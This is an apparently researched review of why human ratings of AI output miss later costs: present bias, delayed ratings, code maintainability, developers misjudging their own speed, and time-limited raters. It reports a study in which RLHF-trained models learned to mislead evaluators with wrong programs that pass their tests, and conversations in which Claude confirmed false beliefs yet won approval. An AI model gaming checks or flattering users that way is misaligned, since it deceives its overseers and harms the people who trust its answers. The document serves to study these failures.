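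The method works only if it assumes the right bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Similarly, if a user sensibly preferred throwaway code and an assistant mistook that preference for present bias, it would write a longer and more elaborate program than the user wanted.

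A person's choices alone are not enough to learn their bias. Shah and colleagues explain a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that any set of goals can fit any behaviour if nothing is assumed about how the person makes decisions. A developer who always picks the quick version may want quick code and choose well, or want maintainable code and choose badly. Observing more choices of the same kind can't show which is true.

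Shah and colleagues therefore added the assumption that a person makes decisions in the same way across similar tasks. They also either assumed that the person chooses fairly well or included some tasks in which the person's goals were already known. They then trained a neural network to imitate the decisions of simulated people with various biases. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the harm from the network's own inaccuracy outweighed the gain. They concluded that such systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

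*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how the same ambiguity can mislead a company that wants to help its users. It models an online platform that shows a series of posts or videos. Each user has an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough, and a deliberate self, which decides whether to visit and would like to leave at a sensible time. The platform can see how long people stay but not how much they benefit.

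Four quantities determine the outcome. The average value of an item to the deliberate self is v, and the value of the user's time elsewhere is W per item. After each item, the deliberate self still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive self continues regardless with probability p. If the user visits at all, then:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

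The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the deliberate self wants. The second covers the part after that self has had enough, when the user gains nothing and loses W with every item. The table gives results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
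| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |

A platform can raise the average session from 4 items to 5 either by making its content interesting for longer or by making it more tempting. The first change increases the user's benefit and the second reduces it, but the platform can't tell from session length which has happened. If it keeps making the content more tempting, sessions grow to 8 items, at which point the user gains nothing from visiting. If the content becomes any more tempting than that, the user's deliberate self stays away altogether, and session length drops suddenly to zero.

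A coding assistant that learns from acceptances faces a similar problem. Its acceptance rate may rise because its code has improved or because the code has become easier to accept without considering later costs. The comparison is loose, since accepting code is usually more deliberate than watching another video. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the deliberate self's wishes as the person's real ones, but it is a separate question whether a developer who puts off maintenance is making a mistake.

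Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms combine behavioural data with even small amounts of other evidence about what users value. For code, a company could ask some users before a project starts how much extra time they would spend up front to avoid a given amount of maintenance later, then compare their answers with the versions of the code they accept. It could ask them again after they have worked with the code for a while, but by then regret may reflect new information as well as present bias.

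## How judgments and costs change after delivery

If approval at delivery leaves out later costs, people should think less of an output once those costs reach them, and work that pleased its first user should cause more trouble afterwards. Researchers have looked for the first effect in people's conversations with AI assistants and the second in AI-written code. The evidence from conversations mostly fits the prediction, but the evidence on code is mixed and includes a null result from a randomised experiment.

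### Ratings of advice that users acted on

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude might weaken a user's own judgment. Claude might distort the user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that their colleagues are spying on them. It might make a moral judgment for them, such as declaring their partner abusive, or do something personal for them, such as writing a breakup message that they send unchanged. The researchers called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or what happened next.

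After a smaller model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 graded each of the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check against human graders, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of theirs. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 were severe for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development.

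The researchers also graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the potential was to distort beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened. For example, users reported sending a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote "it wasn't me" or wished they had trusted their own intuition. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in these cases and in those where users had taken on a moral judgment that wasn't their own. But it stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, even though some had ended relationships or confronted people because of them. Most of these users still believed what Claude had confirmed, so they had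 no reason to lower their rating.

The study compares different conversations, so it doesn't show the same person changing a rating. The researchers also identified harm partly from what users wrote, which affects the ratings they found. Someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up, while someone who writes "you've opened my eyes" probably will. A user who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation would not count as harmed. The results show that regret can affect ratings, but not how often users come to regret advice they liked.

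The finding that users liked potentially harmful conversations doesn't depend on these signs, but it has other limits. Users choose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic thinks they rate unusually good and bad ones more often. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. The subject of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the result, since the researchers found a consistent pattern across subjects.

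### Whether a reward model shares the preference

A reward model trained only on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might learn to favour disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained more broadly, to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had an AI model write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to get such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported disempowerment.

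The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With N at 1, the choice is random, and a larger N gives the reward model more influence. If 40% of the answers are disempowering and N is 8, a reward model that always scored such answers highest would select one whenever at least one was available, or about 98% of the time (1 − 0.6⁸). A reward model that always scored them lowest would select one only if all eight were disempowering, or less than 0.1% of the time (0.4⁸). If the scores were unrelated to whether an answer was disempowering, the share would stay at 40%.

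With Anthropic's reward model, the share of disempowering answers changed little as N increased. The reward model therefore neither amplified nor corrected the preference in users' ratings. It may have scored disempowering answers higher in some conversations and lower in others, which would leave the average roughly unchanged.

The test conversations were not typical of real use, and the AI judge sometimes judged two answers with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

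### Asking the same people twice

Unlike the Claude study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected two ratings of the same conversation from the same person. Eight people spent two weeks using BITE, a browser extension built by the researchers. When someone's conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini was about one of nine everyday topics, such as travel or homework, BITE prompted them for ratings on a five-point scale. It prompted them again when they opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation. The email suggested but didn't confirm that the person had acted on the advice.

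BITE recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. When they changed a rating, it was usually for the worse.

| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness (higher is worse) | 15 | 0 |

Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points, the only statistically significant change among the five qualities. The p-value was 0.045, meaning that a change at least this large would occur 4.5% of the time if trust hadn't really changed. But if none of the five qualities had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

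The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. Clarity ratings fell in 29 of the 71 pairs and rose in none, which would almost never happen by chance if the pairs were independent, yet the p-value was 0.068. The researchers probably compared averages for each participant, which would make the sample eight people, and only a few of them may have lowered their clarity ratings.

The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently described a workplace policy to colleagues after reading about it in ChatGPT, and one of them replied that the policy no longer applied. Another followed a recipe that had seemed useful, found parts of it confusing and ended up with less food than expected, though this conversation was not among those rated. Both had learned something new, so present bias isn't needed to explain their change of opinion. Opinions could also improve,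 as when one participant raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading papers on the same subject.

The study had no comparison group that rated the conversations again without receiving a related email, so some of the change may come from being asked twice. One participant said the repeated questions had made them notice how readily the AI agreed with them. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations, and coding was not one of the nine topics. BITE shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings during ordinary use, but eight people are too few to show how much ratings usually fall.

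### Whether AI-written code is harder to change

The effort of maintaining code falls on whoever changes it next. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured that effort directly. First, developers added a feature to a small web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Then 75 new developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. About 95% of all participants were professionals.

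The new developers took a median of 136 minutes with the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with the code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. An automatic score of how easy the code was to maintain didn't differ significantly either. The original developers had finished sooner with AI, by a median of 30.7%, so the experiment found that AI saved time before delivery and found no sign that it made the code harder to work with later.

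However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate cost. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 developers in the second stage but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. A second analysis, which adjusted for the original developer's skill, was compatible with code from habitual AI users taking anywhere from 46% less time to 33% more.

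The new developers in the second stage were assigned at random, so differences in their skill should balance out. But the original developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Those who used it already preferred to work that way, and more of them were beginners in Java, so a difference in the code could come from its author as well as from the AI. The measurements were also rough, because about half of the participants took breaks and many had to estimate their working time afterwards.

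The developers did the work between October 2024 and January 2025, before most of them could have used AI agents that complete whole tasks. Sometimes several new developers received the same version, but they worked on it separately, so no code went through more than one extension in a row. A single extension might never touch the six copies of a date conversion that will all need correcting next year.

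In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source projects. Pull requests are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before merging. The researchers followed each line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. They were testing a worry raised by GitClear, a company that had reported a rise, as AI assistants spread, in code that developers rewrite or undo within two weeks.

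By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of the lines from AI agents and 34.5% of the lines from people, with every pull request weighted equally. Within the same project, a surviving line from an agent was 17% less likely to be changed at any given time than one from a person (hazard ratio 0.83). The two did not differ in the first two weeks, the period that had worried GitClear, and most of the gap appeared after 90 days.

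Agent code may not last longer than human code, though. A few very large pull requests contained much of the code, and when every line counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.20. Among pull requests merged into the same project in the same month, the ratio for Copilot, Codex and similar assistants was 0.96, also with a wide interval. The evidence better supports the conclusion that developers did not change agent code sooner than human code.

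A line of code that nobody changes may still be bad. Developers may leave it alone because it is hard to understand or because they don't know it has a flaw. The login page that lets an attacker read the customer records could stay the same for years, and it would count as a success in this study.

Rahman and colleagues therefore used keywords in developers' descriptions of each change to identify the reason for it. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to agent code and 32.5% of the changes to human code, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. They warn against reading these shares as defect rates because they didn't check the keyword method against human judgments.

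Other research found more repairs to agents' work than to people's. Rahman and colleagues cite Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, who found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's were followed within 30 days by another pull request fixing the work. They also cite Xia and Miller, who found that developers replaced agent and human code at similar rates but made more corrections to agent code. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree partly because they counted different things over different periods, but they didn't test this.

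Rahman and colleagues followed only code that projects had already accepted, so the study can't show what would have happened to the agent code that maintainers rejected, or how much work rejecting it took. Developers also decide which tasks to give to an agent. The researchers compared code within the same project and, in one analysis, for the same type of task, but they couldn't account for how difficult the tasks were. Some of the "human" code may also have been written with undisclosed AI help.

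A project's maintenance costs also depend on how much code it has. Borg and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by He and others on the effect of adopting Cursor, based on 806 GitHub projects. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopt a tool with the change in others over the same period. Projects produced code much faster after adopting Cursor, but the code became more complex and automatic checks gave substantially more warnings. The method removes steady differences between projects, but it can't fully rule out that some adopted Cursor just as they began a burst of ambitious work, which would have made their code more complex anyway.

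These results can all be true. If AI doubles the amount of code and each line is as good as a person's, the project still has twice as much to maintain. A developer who rates one function at a time is not prompted to judge the total. However, warnings and complexity are only predictors of later maintenance costs, and some of the extra code may be worth maintaining.

### How fast developers feel and how fast they are

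People can also misjudge a cost they have already incurred. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. According to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), data from February to June 2025 showed that tasks took about 20% longer with AI. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

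METR assigned tasks at random, so the extra time is good evidence of the effect of allowing AI, at least for these developers and the tools of early 2025. METR (2025) was more confident that people are bad at estimating how AI affects their speed than that AI slows developers down. These poor estimates are a problem for any remedy that only asks for ratings later, because the developers had already finished the work when they gave their final estimates. They still couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

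METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new participants, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, explains that the comparison required developers to do some work without AI, but many now depend on it so much that they refused. If the people and tasks that benefit most from AI drop out, the measured saving will be too small. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR concludes that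 AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. The earlier slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. The second experiment doesn't show that developers have become better at judging their own speed, and METR still warns that these self-assessments can be quite unreliable.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found the same mismatch between self-reports and measurements in other studies. It suggests that AI saves time on new code, but that the saving shrinks or reverses in established projects. This would help explain why METR's first experiment, which used established projects, found a slowdown when many others found a gain. None of the reviewed studies was designed to test this idea. If it is right, developers who judge an assistant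 in the first weeks of a project will judge it when it saves them the most time.

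## How time limits and confident wording hide errors from raters

A rater can only predict how much maintenance a program will need, but an error is already in the program when it is delivered, and enough checking would reveal it. Raters have limited time and effort, so they check what is quick and easy to check and infer the rest.

Suppose a rater has five minutes to judge a 200-line program. They can skim the code, run it and try two ordinary inputs, but they don't have time to work out what happens when the input file is empty or when two people use the program at once. They assume that tidy code that has worked so far will keep working. That assumption is often right, because careless work tends to look careless, but it is wrong when a program does well on everything the rater checks and badly elsewhere.

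### What raters check

Hosking and colleagues found signs of this kind of inference when they showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different request. A mismatch with the request doesn't make an answer's facts wrong, but crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the mismatched answers. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression led people to expect other faults. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, which people can recognize without checking any facts.

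Raters paid per judgment earn less per hour when they check thoroughly. At a hypothetical $2 per judgment, a rater who takes 5 minutes on each earns $24 an hour, while one who takes 15 minutes earns $8. A bonus for correct judgments could widen this gap. If the longer check raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, the fast rater still makes 8.4 correct judgments an hour and the slow one makes 3.6. Deducting more than $5 for each wrong judgment would make the slow check pay better, but the company would need to know the right answers to some of the tasks.

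People may not check for long even when nobody hurries them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an AI assistant's answers to everyday problems, such as choosing an apartment. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief. Half of the participants received each answer straight away. They spent an average of 81 seconds reading it and about as long deciding what to change, with no upper time limit on either step, and accepted 39% of the flawed answers unchanged. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, which they could do by rereading the brief. Only one found a factual error, which required comparing the answer with its source.

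Zheng and colleagues later explained each flaw and asked people whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it accepted the flawed paragraph 24% of the time. Those who remembered only suspecting a problem accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Such memories are unreliable, but they suggest that people rarely reject a paragraph over a vague doubt if settling it would take more work.

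Raters may also remember little about what they compared. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. Others may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Still, people who defend the wrong answer as their own choice probably chose based on an overall impression.

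### Three minutes per question, ten per program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people with a time limit approve wrong outputs, and whether RLHF makes this more common. They trained two models that were small even by 2024 standards. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

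The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them 3 minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups probably rated better than average, because the researchers had started with 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs, then removed the least accurate or most careless after a practice round.

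Raters earned $3 for a correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, they earned $9 for a fully confident judgment that was right, $1 for one that was wrong, and $2 for answering "unsure". A rater with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability.

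For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare AI answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so during training a program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this score and human judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments. The researchers measured real correctness with the full set of tests, an average of 34 per problem.

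After training, people approved more of the models' work, but its correctness barely changed. The table also shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
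| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, and adding more evaluators would not have solved the problem. If three independent people each have a 65.1% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority will approve it about 72% of the time, so voting makes things worse. Voting helps a little when each person's chance is 41.0%, because a majority will then approve the wrong answer about 37% of the time.

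The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for passages before and after training. For programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while the original model's typically failed the first. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

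Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the score. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests the narrow score caused most of the harm.

### Whether the training was realistic

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of the effect. They found that the training code cut each story to a small part of its length before passing it to the model. They used another AI model to check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 89% of them lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could assess whether an argument was persuasive but not whether it was true.

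Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the task-specific reward model.

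In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long article either. That is a fair defence of withholding the story, but a weaker one of shortening the stories for the model being trained, which could not learn to answer correctly without the relevant text, however good the raters were. They reply that such shortening is common outside the largest AI companies, but their original paper did not mention it.

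The critique casts less doubt on the programming result. The experiment's code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. Nobody appears to have retested the result.

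The critique concerns how the models were trained, so it does little to undermine the false positive rates measured before RLHF. Before RLHF, evaluators who could read the passage approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, and those who could run the programs approved about 30% of the incorrect programs. The evidence that RLHF raises these rates is weaker, and now rests mainly on ten students judging programs from one small model.

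### Confident wording

A rater who can't check a claim may judge it by how confidently the assistant states it. Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

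Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). Part of this correlation may arise because people describe an answer as assertive when they think it is good. But the comparison with the researchers' own checks shows that a confident tone made crowdworkers worse at finding errors, regardless of how it affected their overall ratings.

More recent research also looks at how people use an AI's advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost stopped saying "I don't know", gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. When nothing depended on accuracy, they also gave fewer correct answers than people without AI, so some must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right.

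An AI's stated certainty can have only a small effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), that confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

Having the AI say when it is unsure can reduce acceptance of its errors, but it can also reduce acceptance of its correct contributions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes two ways of adding these hedges. In the first, the researchers hedged only contributions they knew to be wrong, and acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34%. A real assistant doesn't know which of its contributions are wrong, so in the second, the hedges depended on the AI's own uncertainty, and 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct contributions. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to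 41%, but acceptance of the hedged correct contributions fell much further, from 87% to 49%.

Hedging some answers could also make errors in the unhedged ones more convincing, because people may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. The evidence for this is mixed. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62% when the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, but fell from 51% to 37% when the researchers placed the hedges.

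The effect of a warning also depends on its form. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual fragments of text made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding errors. Marking it on the relations between claims led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's warnings instead of checking for themselves. Reading a warning is quick, so a rater with little time may do that instead of checking the claim.

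An assistant can also seem reliable because it has been attentive. In the other half of the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before answering. Participants then read the answer for 55 seconds instead of 81 and accepted 52% of the flawed answers instead of 39%. They accepted 60% of answers when the flaw was in a part of the plan that the questions had covered, compared with 43% when it was in another part. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a smart lock themselves, follow their preference and still miss the installation deadline. Participants also accepted more correct answers, so the questions made them more accepting in general.

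### Length and formatting

Length and formatting are even easier to see than confidence. Much of the evidence on them comes from arenas, websites where a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The sites use these votes to rank models publicly, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a site to compare models that AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were of similar length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Haste doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers had discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers.

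A much larger dataset shows smaller effects once researchers separate length from other features. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They adjusted for which model wrote each answer and for more than a dozen features of presentation. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which raises its chance from 50% to 52.6% in an otherwise even contest. The same difference in length raised the odds by 8.3%, and the same difference in variety of vocabulary raised them by 16.8%.

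Voters may have good reasons for these preferences, since a longer answer may be more complete and headings can make it easier to use. If style only misled voters, removing its influence should make a ranking agree more closely with tests of what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings with an index that combines many such tests. The original ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72. It fell to 0.70 after they adjusted for formatting and to 0.64 after they adjusted for all the features, so the adjustments may have removed some real information about quality. To find out how much style misleads people, researchers would need to vary the presentation while keeping the content the same.

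Votes also largely reflect substance. In Huang and colleagues' arena, models' ratings correlated at 0.73 with their progress on tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills. This is consistent with raters noticing large differences in ability but missing particular errors.

A longer answer could make an error easier to find, by showing the reasoning, or harder, by burying the error in text. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge AI answers to 15 reasoning questions, seven of which ended in a wrong conclusion. The estimated chance of catching the error was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. With only seven wrong answers divided among three lengths, the difference could easily come from the particular questions. Even the "long" answers had no more than 150 words, so the result is weak evidence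 about a 1,000-line program. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how several evaluators scored AI answers, dense answers with many references satisfied the evaluators even when the answers were of doubtful quality, and hid contradictions and factual errors.

### Whether more time helps

More time can reveal an error only if the rater would recognise it. Suppose that a rater examines half of the remaining code every 10 minutes, and let k be the chance that they recognise the error when they reach it. After t minutes:

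Chance of finding the error = k × (1 − 0.5^(t/10))

Extending the review from 10 minutes to 30 raises the chance of catching an ordinary bug, with k = 0.9, from 45% to 79%. For a flaw that takes specialist knowledge to recognise, with k = 0.2, the same extension raises the chance from 10% to 17.5%, and no amount of time will raise that chance above 20%.

Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues clearly had too little time to judge the passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes about 15 minutes, five times the limit. Evaluators could search the passage for evidence but could hardly read all of it, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The questions didn't require special expertise, since the correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. But the researchers never varied the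 limit, so they can't say how much the errors would have fallen with 15 minutes.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time available. People with sufficient time were better at judging whether material was relevant, whether it was trustworthy and what position it took. But they still judged trustworthiness poorly, averaging 44.3% without AI and 34.0% with an AI model available throughout. Extra time was least useful for judging trustworthiness when people could spend it consulting the AI.

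Other results are harder to blame on time limits. Friedman and colleagues paid participants $70 an hour, so the participants had no reason to rush, and most of them regularly did analytical work. They still missed most of the errors in the short and long answers. The participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had time to reread the brief but usually didn't. They needed no special knowledge, but lacked a reason to keep looking. A longer time limit would help such raters little unless they also had a specific item to check or a reward for finding a fault.

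A lack of expertise seems to be the main reason reviewers miss some flaws in code. In Liu and colleagues' study, the developers who compared vulnerable programs with repaired versions were far better at judging correctness than security, though the two tasks were much the same. Contractors hired by OpenAI to review code have also missed ordinary bugs despite spending a long time on their reviews.

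Longer reviews also mean fewer ratings for the same money. In fifty hours, raters can make 1,000 three-minute judgments or 200 fifteen-minute ones. Having more judgments is better if raters' mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out when a reward model learns from many judgments. But if most raters miss the same error for the same reason, having more quick judgments is worse, because the reward model will learn to miss that error too. A company could find out which applies by having specialists review a small random sample without a time limit and comparing their verdicts with the quick ones.

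## Why reviewers miss rare but severe costs such as security holes

Extra time also does little to reveal a fault that rarely causes a failure. Suppose a program fails on average once in 1,000 uses. If p is the chance of failure in one use and n is the number of independent trials, then:

Chance of seeing no failure = (1 − p)^n

If a program has a 0.1% chance of failing each time it is tried, someone who tries it 500 times has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. For a rater who tries five inputs, the chance is 99.5%.

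The rule of three estimates the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run of trials without a failure. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean trials at failure rate p, equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Any higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. After 500 trials without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 500, or 1 in 167. Similarly, it takes about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure. The rule is inaccurate for very short records, so they need the full formula, which shows that five clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

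Security holes are harder to find by trial because an attacker chooses the input that triggers them. A rater trying the vulnerable login page types ordinary names, which never contain database code. For this rater p is practically zero, so the chance of seeing no failure stays at 100% however large n is. A thousand more raters who tried the page the same way would learn nothing new.

The attack also usually comes after the rating. If a vulnerable server has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, its owner would have to wait about 300 years for a 95% chance of seeing one.

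### Rare losses learned from experience

People respond differently to a rare risk depending on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

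One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds and 28% of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

Small samples explain much of the difference. Students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem. In a problem where one button had a 10% chance of paying 32 points, 18 of 25 students never saw that outcome. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

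In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) describe Fox and Hadar's argument that people underweight rare events only because they see small samples, but conclude that the underweighting goes beyond this sampling error. If Fox and Hadar are right, showing raters an accurate record of past break-ins could correct the problem, but if Barron and Ursino are right, raters might still give that record too little weight.

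These results are compatible with the experiments Gabaix cites, in which people who mostly knew the odds exaggerated small risks. But a developer who has accepted 200 AI-written functions without a break-in is much like the students with the buttons. Even if each function had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a break-in, 82% of such developers would never have had one.

Experience can also override a description of the odds. When people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to choose the certain loss at first but come to prefer the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. A security warning on every output might lose its influence just as quickly. This extrapolation is tentative because Hertwig and colleagues counted any chance of up to 20% as rare, and each point was worth only two cents.

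### Searching for something rare

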